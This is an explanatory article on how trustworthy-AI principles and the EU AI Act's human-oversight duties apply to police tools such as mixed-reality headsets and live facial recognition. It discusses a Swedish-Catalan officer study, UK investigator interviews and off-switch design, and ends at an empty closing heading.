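# Trustworthy AI in police tools: user control, human oversight and customisable interfaces

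## What trustworthy-AI principles ask of a police tool

Trustworthy AI means AI systems that are lawful, ethical and robust, and that people can understand, supervise and overrule. A group of experts advising the European Commission popularised the term in 2019, and the European Union has since written part of it into law. In policing, it applies to tools such as live facial recognition, which compares faces in a camera feed with a watchlist, software that drafts officers' reports, and headsets that display information during an operation. The principles are general, and officers encounter them only as features of a particular product, such as an off switch, a setting for how readily an alert goes off, or a screen that blocks a drafted report until the officer has reviewed it.

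Suppose an officer wears a mixed reality (MR) headset, which overlays digital content on the real scene, while walking up to a stopped car. The software draws a red outline around the driver to mark him as dangerous. This example is hypothetical, but Umeå University's project page, *To develop a trustworthy AI model for situation awareness*, describes tests of AI with such headsets in vehicle stops, where the danger to a patrol ranges from low to high. *Trustworthy AI and Mixed Reality in Police Interventions* (Brännström, García Laredo and colleagues, 2026) reports on a training exercise in which Swedish and Catalan officers wore MR headsets.

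The power to switch off, question or overrule the warning could sit with the officer, the police agency or the driver. The officer may be able to turn the headset off, dismiss the outline or change what the display shows, and "user control" refers only to these powers. The agency, which bought the headset, decides which databases feed the warnings, how readily they appear and whether officers may turn them off. The driver, who is the person being policed, cannot see the outline, probably does not know it exists and has no control over it. The preamble to the EU's AI Act refers to "a significant degree of power imbalance" in police uses of AI, in a passage quoted at length in *Understanding the impact of the AI act for Law Enforcement*, a guide by the law firm Timelex. Even excellent controls for the officer do little by themselves to correct that imbalance.

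### The seven requirements of 2019

The principles come from the High-Level Expert Group on AI, which the European Commission had set up. Its first draft, in December 2018, drew more than 500 comments, and the group presented the final text on 8 April 2019, according to the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019). The guidelines contain seven requirements. For the headset they come to roughly this:

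1. Human agency and oversight: the people involved can make informed decisions, and somebody supervises the software.
2. Technical robustness and safety: the warnings hold up at night, in rain and when the connection drops.
3. Privacy and data governance: there are limits on whose faces and records the headset may process.
4. Transparency: the officer can find out what set off the outline.
5. Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness: drivers from one group do not draw more false warnings than others.
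6. Societal and environmental well-being: the agency considers what a fleet of such headsets would do to the public's relations with the police.
7. Accountability: somebody answers for a wrong warning and can trace how it arose.

*Establishing and Evaluating Trustworthy AI* (Kowald, Scher and colleagues, 2024), which draws on 183 publications, divides the list differently. It uses six requirements and treats societal and environmental well-being as underlying the rest. That suits police tools fairly well, since an engineer can build a log or a stop button but has no obvious way to build well-being into an interface.

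The guidelines are not legally binding. The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, made human oversight a legal requirement, and its preamble refers to the guidelines. *Human oversight of AI systems*, a legal commentary from In Principle, traces the requirement to the guidelines' principle of respect for human autonomy. It also records the standard objection that there is little reason to expect people to properly supervise a system that outperforms them at a task. The commentary's answer is that only humans can grasp the wider context in which a system operates and the risks it poses there. At the roadside, that context might include a frightened passenger or a driver who does not speak the officer's language.

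### Agency and oversight

Human agency is people's ability to make their own informed decisions when an AI system is involved. Human oversight is narrower and means watching, interpreting and, where needed, overruling or stopping the system. Kowald and colleagues argue against treating the terms as synonyms, as some writers do. They see oversight as one way of protecting agency, and say a system can damage agency in other ways, for instance by deceiving or manipulating people.

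During a traffic stop, the officer oversees the tool, but the driver is the person it may harm. PANELFIT's *Human agency and oversight* reproduces a passage from the 2019 guidelines about supporting "the user's agency". The user of the headset is the officer. Good oversight by the officer protects the driver's agency only indirectly, when the officer notices that a warning is wrong and acts on that.

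Oversight takes three standard forms, which differ in how directly a person is involved in each decision. With a human in the loop, a person makes or approves each decision. Kowald and colleagues give the example of a physician who reviews a system's suggested diagnoses. The headset fits this model if it only displays a warning and leaves the officer to decide whether to order the driver out of the car. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person monitors it and can step in. The headset would fit this model if it called for backup at every warning while a dispatcher watched and could cancel the call. With a human in command, people decide whether, when and how to use the system at all. For example, an agency could rule out the headset for routine traffic checks.

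These forms cannot replace one another. In Principle points out that command may not involve reviewing any individual case, as when people overseeing an AI system that sets salary rises check only that the results as a whole keep to some level of parity. Command of that kind could reveal that the headset flags too many drivers in one district, but it would not help an individual driver when he is flagged. A human in the loop could help him if the officer has the time and information to disagree with the display.

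### Which police tools the AI Act covers

The Act bans some practices outright and subjects "high-risk" systems to detailed requirements, including oversight. A tool that falls into neither category escapes the oversight duties, so classification comes first. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up text of the Act, reproduces Annex III, the list of high-risk uses. Its law enforcement heading covers AI systems that police use to:

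- assess a person's risk of becoming a victim of crime;
- serve as polygraphs or similar tools;
- evaluate the reliability of evidence;
- assess a person's risk of offending or reoffending, where the assessment does not rest solely on profiling, or assess personality traits or past criminal behaviour;
- profile people while detecting, investigating or prosecuting crime.

Police tools also appear under other headings of the annex. The biometrics heading includes remote biometric identification (such as facial recognition at a distance), sorting people by sensitive attributes, and emotion recognition. Another heading includes systems that classify emergency calls or prioritise police dispatches. The annex does not list software that drafts police reports, which seems to count as high-risk only if it also does something listed, such as weighing evidence.

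The headset's status under the EU AI Act depends on what its software detects or infers when it draws the red outline. If it detects a gun on the passenger seat, the oversight duties may not apply, because Annex III has no entry for plain object detection and Solarczyk Krausová (2026), in *The EU AI Act and Criminal Justice*, treats detection of a weapon in someone's hand as permitted. If it infers from the driver's face or movements that he is about to attack, it resembles the body-camera software that predicts an attack in the Timelex guide, which classes such software as emotion recognition and therefore as high-risk. If it treats nervous tics as signs of a "criminal personality", Solarczyk Krausová would place it under the Act's ban on predicting crime solely from profiling or personality traits. A warning that draws on the driver's past record probably counts as risk assessment or profiling,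 both of which are high-risk.

The officer would see the same red outline in all four cases. The attack predictor seems especially hard to distinguish from the banned personality reader, since both would use the same camera to analyse the same face. They differ in whether the software is predicting what the driver will do in the next minute or assessing the driver's character, and a one-word warning does not show which.

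Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), issued for consultation in May, a provider cannot avoid the high-risk category by promising that an officer always makes the final decision. Classification depends on the system's intended purpose, which human involvement does not change. A system can be exempt if it performs a narrow procedural or preparatory task, improves work that a person has already completed, or detects patterns in past decisions without replacing human judgement. Human involvement can help to show that a task is that limited. Systems that profile people cannot use the exemption.

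Under the draft, the Commission would also treat several components as one system where they jointly influence a decision about an individual. A provider could not, for example, sell a number-plate reader, a records search and a headset display as three harmless modules if they were used together to warn an officer that a driver might be dangerous.

### Article 14, duty by duty

Article 14 is the Act's main provision on oversight. It requires the provider (the body that develops or supplies a system) to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The oversight measures must match the system's risk, autonomy and context. The provider can build them into the product or specify them for the deployer (the body that uses the system, here usually a police agency) to implement. Paragraph 4 lists what the overseers must be able to do, "as appropriate and proportionate".

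The people overseeing the system must be able to understand its capacities and limitations, and to monitor it for faults and unexpected behaviour. To support this, Article 13 requires the provider's instructions to state the expected accuracy, the foreseeable circumstances that affect it and, when appropriate, the performance for specific groups of people. The instructions might reveal that the warnings from an officer's headset become less reliable after dark. But they go to the agency, so the officer at the roadside will know about the problem only if the agency has covered it in training or the provider has put it on the display.

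Overseers must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny. This requirement is modest, because a person can know about the bias and still give in to it. *On the Complexities of Testing for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements* (2025) includes a sample checklist item that the overseer "has been made aware" of a tendency to overtrust AI outputs, which one slide in a training session would satisfy. The paper contrasts such checklists with an empirical approach, which tests whether oversight works or compares several oversight designs. For the headset, an agency could stage vehicle stops with false warnings and count how many of the warnings officers reject. This would be slower and more expensive than a checklist, but far more informative.

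The next ability is to interpret the output correctly. A red outline could mean a visible weapon, a number-plate hit or a score above some threshold, and each calls for a different response. *Fundamental considerations for the use of explainable AI in law enforcement* (Zocholl, Stampouli and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Europol's Innovation Lab, argues that the explanations people need differ strongly between uses, and between officers and the people affected. An officer at the car window needs a cue that takes a second to read, while a driver who contests the stop months later needs the data and the reasons. Article 14 covers the overseer's understanding, and other rules cover the driver's.

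Overseers must be able to decide, "in any particular situation", not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output. An officer wearing a headset can override a warning by ignoring the outline, but cannot unsee it, and a partner who received the same warning may already have a hand on a weapon. No product feature can settle whether the agency will support or discipline an officer who ignores a warning if the driver then attacks.

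Finally, they must be able to intervene in the system's operation or interrupt it with a "stop" button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt "in a safe state". For a headset, the safe state is presumably a clear view, because an outline that stayed frozen in place after the driver had moved would be worse than no outline. For remote biometric identification, Article 14(5) also requires two people to check a match before anyone acts on it, though EU or national law may exempt the police from this requirement.

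### The agency's share

Article 26 requires the deployer, here the police agency, to follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority", as well as the necessary support. The agency must also monitor the system and keep the automatic logs under its control, generally for at least six months. If it has reason to think that even correct use creates a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend the system and alert the provider and the regulator. The agency's staffing duty matters as much in practice as the provider's design duty, because a well-designed override on a headset fails if the only officer allowed to use it is untrained.

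There is a gap between the two duties. In Principle observes that the provider must make oversight possible but need not prevent the system from running without it, while no sentence in the Act plainly orders deployers to exercise oversight. Read literally, Article 26 specifies only who should oversee the system if anyone does. The commentary calls this an essential defect but argues against the literal reading. The Act's preamble treats oversight as necessary for safety, and deployers must follow instructions that must describe the oversight measures. Article 27 also requires certain deployers to assess the effect on fundamental rights before first use, and the assessment must cover how they will implement oversight.

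The argument is strong for police because Article 27 covers bodies governed by public law. Its weak point is that it depends on the provider's instructions, and a careless provider might include nothing useful on oversight. Timelex describes a related problem, which is that the Act leaves providers room to shift oversight work to the agency, which then has to find the staff and time. For most police systems outside biometrics, the provider also assesses its own compliance. An agency that wants usable controls has to ask for them before it buys.

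An agency can also become a provider if it substantially modifies a high-risk system, or changes the purpose of another system in a way that makes it high-risk. For example, a police force that adapted a general-purpose headset assistant to rate drivers would itself have to meet the Article 14 duties.

Deployers must normally tell people when a high-risk system helps to make decisions about them, but for law enforcement the Act refers to the information rules in the EU's separate directive on police data. The rights assessment under Article 27 must identify the groups likely to be affected and describe arrangements for complaints. Article 26 sets stricter rules for facial searches of recorded footage. Police looking for a suspect must request authorisation from a court or an administrative authority within 48 hours, except when making a first identification from objective facts linked to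 the offence. They may not base a decision with adverse legal effects solely on the system's output. All these provisions rely on other people to act before deployment or after the event, and none lets a driver halt or refuse the headset during the stop.

### When the duties start

As of December 2026, Articles 14 and 26 do not yet apply to police tools. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted on 8 July, moved the start date for all Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, on the ground that technical standards and national authorities were behind schedule. It also weakened the general duty on AI literacy. Providers and deployers must now take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a given level. It kept the requirement that overseers have the necessary competence and training.

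A high-risk system that reached the market or entered service before 2 December 2027 comes under the rules only if its design changes significantly after that date. However, providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not the design has changed. According to the preamble to the amending regulation, the grace period applies to the type and model, so one unit lawfully sold before the cutoff covers later units of the same design. A headset model first sold in November 2027 could therefore reach new police forces throughout 2028 and 2029 without having to meet Article 14. The ban on predicting crime from personality alone has no such delay and has applied since 2 February 2025.

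Many of the features these duties call for predate the law or developed outside it. The table pairs each 2019 requirement with features of police tools, or of the rules around them, that put it into practice. Only one row includes something that the person being policed holds.

| Requirement | Features that put it into practice | Who holds the control |
|---|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | Off switch, override, display settings, human check before action, forced review of drafted reports | Officer, within limits that the agency sets |
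| Technical robustness and safety | Halt in a safe state, backup plans for failures, stated accuracy | Provider designs them; officer triggers the halt |
| Privacy and data governance | Limits on the records and watchlists a tool can search, blurring of bystanders in video | Agency |
| Transparency | Instructions for use, confidence scores, explanations beside an alert | Provider supplies them; agency and officer use them |
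| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Accuracy figures for different groups, alert thresholds chosen with those figures in view | Agency |
| Societal and environmental well-being | No control in the tool itself; the decision whether to deploy it, after a rights assessment | Agency |
| Accountability | Logs and audit trails (records of who used a tool, when, on what data and with which settings), complaint procedures | Agency keeps the records; the person policed can complain |

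## Deriving features from principles: a study with Swedish and Catalan officers

Before engineers build a feature such as a warning or a stop button, they need to know what it must do, for whom and within what limits. Finding this out is called requirements elicitation. They interview or observe the people who will use the system, and sometimes people it will affect, then turn what they learn into a list of requirements that designers can build to and test. For a police headset, a requirement might be a function, such as showing whether a car is stolen, or a constraint, such as never storing passengers' faces.

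Brännström and colleagues think ethical principles have the best chance of entering a design during elicitation, because developers are then choosing which data a system may use, how much it may do by itself and which risks they will accept. They cite a survey in which few developers reported using elicitation methods suited to AI problems such as fairness and explainability. Officers also have to explain what they need from a kind of tool that most of them have never used. In Umeå University's *AI in future police work is now being developed in Umeå*, Jonas Hansson, a former police officer and co-author of the study, says the challenge is to get officers to analyse their needs while seeing new possibilities for problems "they may not be fully aware of". The team therefore taught the officers before questioning them.

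### Two workshops and a vehicle stop

The researchers ran the same two-day programme twice, first with 20 instructors at the Police School of Catalonia in October 2023 and then with 19 at Umeå University's Unit of Police Work in February 2024. The Catalan group consisted of ten women and ten men with 12 to 19 years of service. The Swedish group included three women, and its members had served for 9 to 37 years. All 39 were active officers who also taught, so they knew police procedure well but did not represent patrol officers in general.

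The programme began with a workshop on trustworthy AI. Short videos introduced the seven requirements of 2019, and small groups then played a card game in which they discussed the people, technologies and risks involved in a law enforcement case. The organisers tried not to steer anyone towards an ethical position. In the next workshop the officers tried the Microsoft HoloLens, an MR headset. Facilitators watched each wearer's view on an external screen and placed arrows and holograms in it for the officer to follow. The officers also pinned virtual objects to walls and tables and typed on virtual keyboards.

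After the workshops, the officers did a standard training exercise in stopping a vehicle. They worked in pairs and were told that a wanted suspect was in the car ahead. The role player at the wheel had instructions to obey commands and, if ordered out from a distance, to try to hide a knife under the car as he got out. Some pairs stayed behind cover and gave orders, while others moved in and arrested him by hand.

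The headsets were switched off throughout the exercise so that the officers could feel the equipment on their heads without reacting to any particular software. That is reasonable in an early design study, but no officer had to read a warning while watching a suspect's hands, so the exercise cannot show whether a display would have helped or distracted them. Distraction is a serious possibility. Brännström and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Engelbrecht and Lukosch, which found that augmented reality gave experienced officers redundant information and compromised their attention on site. The 39 participants had served for more than 17 years on average.

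The scenario probably shaped the answers too, since the exercise covered only dangerous vehicle stops. Officers who have just arrested a man with a hidden knife are likely to ask for weapon detectors. They might have asked for much less after stopping someone for a broken tail light.

### How remarks became requirements

The officers then did a pluralistic walkthrough, a usability method in which future users work through printed mock-ups of an interface with its designers present. They received illustrations of a traffic stop and wrote on them what information they would want, when, and how the headset should present it.

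The researchers labelled each remark with one or more short codes and sorted the codes into 12 categories, such as information about the suspect, the vehicle or the surroundings. They then grouped the categories under the three stages of a decision model that the Swedish police use. In that model, an officer perceives a situation, defines it by judging whether it calls for intervention, and reacts.

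One Catalan officer, for example, asked for facial recognition to compare the person in the car with a photo of its owner. The researchers coded this remark as "facial recognition" and "identity verification" and filed both under suspect information. They later placed both features in the highest of three risk tiers.

A Swedish officer wanted warnings at three levels of danger: level 1 for a person in a general police register, level 2 for the register of suspects and level 3 for the criminal register. The researchers coded this as a "hierarchical danger classification". The danger level would depend on the driver's history with the police rather than their behaviour during the stop, and a driver could reach level 2 without a conviction.

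Another Swedish officer wrote, "Prevent intervention if it is not necessary." The researchers coded this as "intervention threshold" and "minimize unnecessary actions", and included "unnecessary intervention indicators" in the category for information about officers. Of the remarks printed in the paper, this one would probably help drivers most. Yet the idea is missing from the researchers' final table of features and from all three systems they later imagined.

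The final table also omits requests for user control. Swedish officers asked for a physical on/off button and for a say in where and when information appears in their view. The researchers coded these remarks, but the table consists almost entirely of things for the system to detect, look up or display. The omission probably comes from sorting the remarks mainly by type of information, since the researchers do recommend confidence indicators and a way to override suggestions in their discussion. Even so, a developer who worked only from the table would build the warnings but could leave out the on/off button.

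The paper prints a sample of the remarks and does not count how many officers wanted each feature. Two of the Catalan officers in the sample asked for facial recognition, but we can't tell how many wanted it overall.

### Usefulness, ease of use and trust

The questionnaire had 18 statements about a "SmartDigitalCompanion", each answered on a seven-point scale from full agreement to full disagreement. Twelve statements came from the Technology Acceptance Model, a standard tool from the 1980s that links people's willingness to use a technology to how useful and easy to use they expect it to be. The other six concern trust and come from a questionnaire that Martín-Moncunill, García Laredo and Nieves (2024) developed in *POTDAI* after finding no existing tool that met their criteria in a review of 3,204 articles. All three also co-wrote the police study.

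The officers had tried a general-purpose headset but had to imagine the companion, which did not exist, so their answers measure their hopes for the technology. Apparently all 39 agreed that the companion would be useful for their work, and about 30 expected its information to be clear enough for them to understand its decisions.

The trust items need more care, because the researchers reverse-scored three of the six (items 14, 17 and 18) so that a high score always means more trust. Just over half of the officers, 20 of 39, agreed that they would feel observed, watched or judged by the system (item 16). On the likeliest reading of the response columns:

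- 26 agreed that working with it could lead to overconfidence and dependency (item 15);
- 25 agreed that when unsure how to proceed, they would normally follow its recommendations (item 17);
- 24 agreed that they could easily detect when its indications were wrong and redirect the situation (item 14).

Many officers foresaw becoming dependent on the system, but many also expected to defer to it in exactly the situations where they would be least able to check it. They had no basis for believing they would notice its errors, since they had never seen it make one.

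The scoring also counts willingness to follow the system when unsure as a sign of confidence, although this could be automation bias. Martín-Moncunill and colleagues start from evidence that users' subjective confidence can affect whether they use a system more than its effectiveness does. If so, a high trust score is weak evidence that officers would rely on the system only when it was right.

The researchers also tested whether answers varied with age, years of service or sex. Testing 18 items against these three characteristics in three groupings (Catalonia, Sweden and both together) makes 162 tests. Nineteen were significant at the 5% level. Chance alone would produce about eight, and the paper reports no correction for the number of tests. Ten of the 19 were differences between women and men, mostly on ease of use. That is more than chance would readily explain, but the Swedish comparison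 included only three women.

In the combined sample, longer-serving officers were less inclined to agree that the system would make their work safer, but neither group showed this pattern by itself. The result may reflect a difference between the countries, because the Swedish officers had served longer on average and also tended to agree less with this statement.

### Three imagined systems

The researchers sorted the features into low, medium and high risk and described a system for each tier, each building on the one before. None of the three systems exists, and the 2026 paper still describes them all as "envisioned", although Umeå University's *Research projects* lists the project as completed on 1 October 2024.

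The basic version, GUARDIAN, would show facts such as the car's specifications, whether it is stolen or wanted, traffic conditions, nearby bystanders and the estimated arrival time of backup. It would raise no alerts. GUARDIAN+ would add criminal record lookups, detection of passengers and hidden objects, tracking of suspicious activity, boxes around people and objects, and written warnings that the officer has to actively check. GUARDIAN++ would add facial and tattoo recognition, weapon detection, and assessments of the suspect's mental state and the officer's own stress. It would also use voice warnings, sounds and flashing signals to prompt an immediate reaction.

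The red outline in the traffic-stop example is close to what the officers requested, which included a red line or a blinking red ring around a suspicious car. The researchers put flashing risk indicators in the high tier and written warnings about suspicion in the medium tier, so the tiers partly reflect how strongly a display prompts the officer to react.

The study's tiers do not match the AI Act's categories. GUARDIAN+ is medium-risk in the study, but the researchers describe its flagging of people with prior records as automated profiling, which is high-risk under the Act. Weapon detection is in the study's top tier but may not be subject to the Act's oversight duties. An agency therefore could not use the tiers to work out its legal duties. The tiers are still useful to a designer, since a loud alarm can startle an officer into acting when the same information in a line of text would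 not.

### The 15 questions

The researchers compared the versions using a checklist from *An Abbreviated Assessment List to Support the Responsible Development and Use* (Dignum, Nieves and colleagues, 2021). It condenses a longer self-assessment list that the expert group behind the 2019 guidelines published in July 2020, after a pilot with over 350 stakeholders (European Commission, *Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ALTAI) for self-assessment*, 2020). Each of the 15 answers scores 2 if the organisation has dealt with the matter sufficiently and can show evidence, 1 if it has considered the matter but not fully satisfied the criteria, and 0 if it has not addressed it.

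The study does not add up the scores, so the table gives the totals beside two questions that directly concern control.

| Version | Ease of deactivation or removal | Access to the service without AI | Total out of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GUARDIAN | 2 | 2 | 26 |
| GUARDIAN+ | 1 | 1 | 20 |
| GUARDIAN++ | 0 | 0 | 7 |

In the original list, deactivation concerns how easily people can deactivate or remove a system and its data once they no longer want or need it. This is more about withdrawing the whole system than turning off a display during a stop, so the score can fall without the off switch getting worse. Brännström and colleagues give GUARDIAN++ a 0 partly because biometric data would persist. A good off button would not raise that score, since the driver's face would remain on file.

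The question about access without AI changed more in the study. Dignum and colleagues wrote it to check whether people have a full alternative to AI systems that replace or complement public services. On a literal reading, all three versions would score 2, because police can stop cars without headsets. The researchers instead used the question to judge how dependent officers might become. They gave GUARDIAN+ a 1 because officers might rely too heavily on its alerts, and GUARDIAN++ a 0 because they might come to depend on it entirely. Dependence is arguably more useful for a police force to consider, since a manual procedure is a poor fallback for officers who have lost the habit of using it. But the study did not measure dependence, so the scores are the researchers' guesses.

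The score for the right to contest also falls from 2 to 1 to 0. In the original, this question concerns whether users can contest a system's decisions or demand human intervention. The researchers gave the basic GUARDIAN full marks because officers would keep their decision-making authority. That score did not reflect whether a driver could challenge a stop caused by a wrong database entry. The researchers recognise the danger elsewhere, giving even the basic version only a 1 on fundamental rights because outdated vehicle data could lead to unjust stops.

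Dignum and colleagues describe their list as a quick scan that reflects an organisation's understanding and concern, and warn against treating it as a full measure of quality or as evidence of legal compliance. Because there was no system to inspect, the scores are predictions of how hard each criterion would be to meet. For example, GUARDIAN gets a 2 for open-source code because its developers could in principle publish the code, whereas a real product with closed code would get a 0. The study's researchers also did the scoring themselves, and one of them, Juan Carlos Nieves, had helped to write the list.

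The result is also partly circular, because the researchers put the features they considered riskiest into GUARDIAN++ and then found it to be the riskiest version. The fall from 26 to 7 largely follows from that sorting. The differences between questions are more informative. Security, accessibility and clear ownership each lose only one point between the basic and the most advanced version, while privacy, data minimisation, deactivation, reliance and the right to contest drop from full marks to zero. If the researchers' judgement is sound, better engineering could keep GUARDIAN++ secure but would do much less to keep people in control of it.

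### What investigators want to keep for themselves

Investigators at a desk usually have longer to deal with a warning than officers at the roadside, who have seconds. For *Towards User-Centred Design of AI-Assisted Decision-Making in Law Enforcement* (2025), Nowack, Alrajeh and colleagues interviewed 12 criminal investigators from three teams in one unnamed UK agency. The investigators work through very large volumes of data, some of it distressing. The researchers were designing a system to flag criminal behaviour in that data and, unlike the Umeå project, produced a prototype.

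The interviewers could only take notes, because the agency's work is confidential. Two researchers separately extracted requirements from the notes and compared their results. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, they scored 0.42 to 0.52 for the first three interviews and 0.62 to 0.86 for the rest. Brännström and colleagues report no such check on their coding. The interviews yielded 827 distinct requirements, but those describing what the system should do remain secret. The published findings cover the qualities the investigators wanted in the system and the tasks they wanted people to keep.

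The investigators worried about speed, though one would accept a slower tool if it was more accurate. They defined accuracy as understanding context "like a human can". They wanted a short summary of the reasons for each result, and one preferred an open statement of uncertainty to a confident guess. They also wanted the tool to adapt when offenders changed their behaviour or the government changed its guidance. When asked which quality mattered most, two of the investigators chose ease of use.

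The investigators wanted people to keep several tasks:

- assessing input whose context the software might miss;
- agreeing on which kinds of behaviour it should look for, and updating them;
- reviewing its results before anyone relies on them;
- making the final decision, with the option of deciding manually whatever the system predicts.

Specialists would handle other controls, with data scientists monitoring performance and data protection officers approving the data. One investigator suggested a check "maybe every month or year", which is a wide range for a system that handles new material daily.

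Both studies found that police users want AI to help them but want to make the decisions themselves. For investigators, that means reading the reasons for a result, going back to the source material and correcting the result. An officer at a car window can hardly do that, so a feature that gives an investigator control, such as a summary report, could be useless or even dangerous in a headset.

The investigators' willingness to correct the system is encouraging, and some were happy to explain their corrections so that it could learn from them. But the design relies heavily on their vigilance. Nowack and colleagues trained several models for each kind of behaviour to avoid missing instances of it. If a flag from any one model is enough, this will also produce more false alarms, which one investigator had already complained about in an existing tool. The researchers also expect reviewers to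 catch biased results and their corrections to improve later versions. If a tired reviewer accepts a biased result, however, the system could learn from the error as if it were correct.

Correcting a system may also lower people's trust in it. The paper cites an experiment by Honeycutt and colleagues in which people who gave feedback to a system trusted it less and thought it less accurate than people who gave none, whether or not its accuracy had changed. That could be good for oversight, but it conflicts with the hope that involving users will make them trust the tool.

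Nowack and colleagues conclude that such a system is very unlikely ever to be fully automated. Interviews with twelve investigators are poor evidence for a forecast about technology, especially one about their own jobs, and the researchers accept that their findings do not generalise to other settings. The interviews are much better evidence of which decisions these investigators think a person should make.

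### Asking people outside the police

Neither study included anyone as a member of the public whom the police might stop or investigate. *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation* (Jorgensen, Reilly and colleagues, 2026) describes a one-day UK workshop where 11 community representatives and 4 academics joined 15 participants from the police. In mixed groups, they rated 13 police uses of AI as green (deploy with minimal checks), amber (deploy only in specific contexts with rigorous checks) or red (do not deploy), with racial bias as an explicit concern.

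The participants were broadly open to AI and rejected only three uses outright. All three groups that rated live facial recognition chose amber. But all four groups that rated tools for predicting an individual's risk of offending chose red, and they objected more to the premise of these tools than to how developers had built them.

A study like the one in Sweden and Catalonia makes it hard to object to its premise. Brännström and colleagues started from the question of whether police should use AI-based interactive systems during interventions at all, but they then asked officers what the headset should show, when and how, which assumes there will be a headset. A proposal to grade drivers by the police registers they appear in could therefore become a requirement without anyone having to defend it. A mixed group might well have removed it, since it resembles the risk prediction that the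 UK groups rejected. Jorgensen and colleagues also cite earlier research on a crime-mapping tool, in which community members were more likely than domain experts to question why the tool should exist.

The UK workshop also has weaknesses. The organisers recruited mainly through the networks of the Police Race Action Plan, a national programme on racial disparities in policing, so even the police participants were unusually engaged with the subject. Every group considered the uses in the same order, so fatigue or earlier discussions may have affected the later ratings. No group considered an MR headset. A future headset study could combine the two methods fairly cheaply by giving community representatives the same printed illustrations of a traffic stop and asking them to mark what they would want if they were the driver.

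## Switches for turning a tool off, pausing it or withdrawing it

One Swedish officer in the headset study wanted a physical button to turn the display on and off or to change the "scene". The officer also wanted no information until they asked for it, and no distractions while the suspect was still moving. Brännström and colleagues do not define a scene, but the officer probably meant a preset selection of information, such as traffic and backup times during the drive and only weapon warnings once the suspect gets out. Such scenes would let an officer reduce what the display shows without turning it off.

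A physical button suits this job better than a menu because an officer can find it by touch while watching the driver's hands. Another Swedish officer suggested navigating by eye movements, but that would pull the officer's gaze away from the driver. An engineer can also wire a button to cut the display's power directly, so it still works when the software freezes. However, the first officer asked only for control over what they saw, so the headset could go dark while its camera kept filming and its software kept assessing the driver.

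### What stops and what keeps running

Turning a police tool off can mean at least six things, and the officer controls only some of them.

| What happens | Who holds the switch | What keeps running | What the person observed gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| The display goes blank | Officer | Camera, analysis, logs, colleagues' displays | An officer who is looking at them and not at a warning |
| The analysis stops | Officer or agency, depending on the set-up | Recording and storage | No new inferences, unless someone analyses the recording later |
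| The sensor stops recording | Officer, under agency rules | Other cameras; data already stored | Privacy, but no record if the officer mistreats them |
| Someone deletes the stored data | Agency, or the provider on its behalf | Copies in case files or other systems | Protection from later searches, but also a loss of evidence |
| A commander ends a deployment | Commander | Follow-up of earlier alerts; stored footage | No more scanning at that place |
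| The agency withdraws the tool | Agency leadership | Old data, other tools, other forces | No use of the tool by that agency while the withdrawal lasts |

In the traffic-stop example, blanking the display does fairly little to protect the driver. It may keep the officer from reacting to a false red outline, but the software could still send the same warning to the officer's partner or log it. The driver would be better protected if the button also stopped the analysis, and the officer would need to know whether it had done so or only blanked the display.

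Stopping the analysis protects people only until someone runs it again. Essex Police uses live facial recognition from vans. After a false alert in Southend in October 2024, staff replayed the CCTV footage at a police station and compared it with the same watchlist at several settings. At a looser setting, the software flagged nine people, four of whom it had not flagged on the day, according to Jennings (2026), in *Equality impact assessment*. Investigating an error is a good reason to replay footage, but it meant that people who had walked past the van were scanned again after it had left.

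The police also keep different kinds of data for different periods. Essex Police state on their website that the system deletes the biometric data of anyone not on the watchlist in under a second, and the force deletes watchlists within 24 hours. The force keeps the CCTV footage for up to 31 days, or longer if a criminal case or complaint requires it. (It gave the figure as 28 days in ecda's *Data Ethics Committee minutes* (2025), from a local advisory committee.) A passer-by's face template is therefore deleted almost at once, but for about a month the police still hold footage from which software could make a new one. The force also keeps details of the people it stops after a correct alert, and it may keep other data for evaluation.

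Deletion depends on someone carrying it out. Police inspectors found that forces had kept custody photographs they should have deleted, according to *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), a Bot Mutiny blog post relaying the Guardian's coverage. The inspectors were examining searches of recorded images, not live cameras. A person whose photograph should have been deleted could still come up as a possible match in such a search.

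When a commander ends a deployment from a van, the van drives away, so people can see that the scanning has stopped. People walking past fixed cameras cannot easily tell whether the system is on. *England*, a news report by the civil liberties group Statewatch, describes a six-month pilot in Croydon, south London, in which the Metropolitan Police attached live facial recognition cameras to lampposts and turned them on remotely.

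The closest thing the public has to an off switch is avoiding the cameras. Essex Police publish the dates and places of deployments several days ahead, unless circumstances are exceptional, and say that avoiding the cameras is not by itself grounds for stopping anyone. People on the watchlist cannot opt out. Avoidance works only for people who have seen the notice and have another route. A driver whom officers have already pulled over does not have that option.

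### Why a tool that does more is harder to turn off

The deactivation scores in the headset study fell partly because the most advanced system would leave biometric data behind. A basic headset that shows whether a car is stolen reads an existing record, so turning it off leaves little behind except perhaps a log of the search. A headset that recognises faces, tracks behaviour and assesses a suspect's mental state creates new records. Turning it off stops it from creating more, but cannot remove copies that may already have reached a colleague's display, the control room or the case file.

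Officers also change how they work. An officer whose headset has alerted them to opening car doors for a year may watch the doors less closely, and would then be worse off without it than an officer who had never worn one. If officers do become this dependent, the off switch will still work but will become less useful the longer they have the tool.

Turning a tool off is also more complicated when officers work in teams. In a vehicle stop, a contact officer usually talks to the occupants while a cover officer watches for threats, and the most advanced system in the study would tailor its information to these roles. If the cover officer turned off their headset, the contact officer might still assume that somebody was seeing the warnings, so the switch would have to notify the other officer too.

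The agency may have its own reasons to keep a tool on. The features in the study include monitoring officers' stress and logging whether they follow dispatch instructions. An agency that used the resulting records to supervise officers would be reluctant to let them switch these features off, and an officer who did so to concentrate might later have to explain the gap in the records.

### The safe default during an incident

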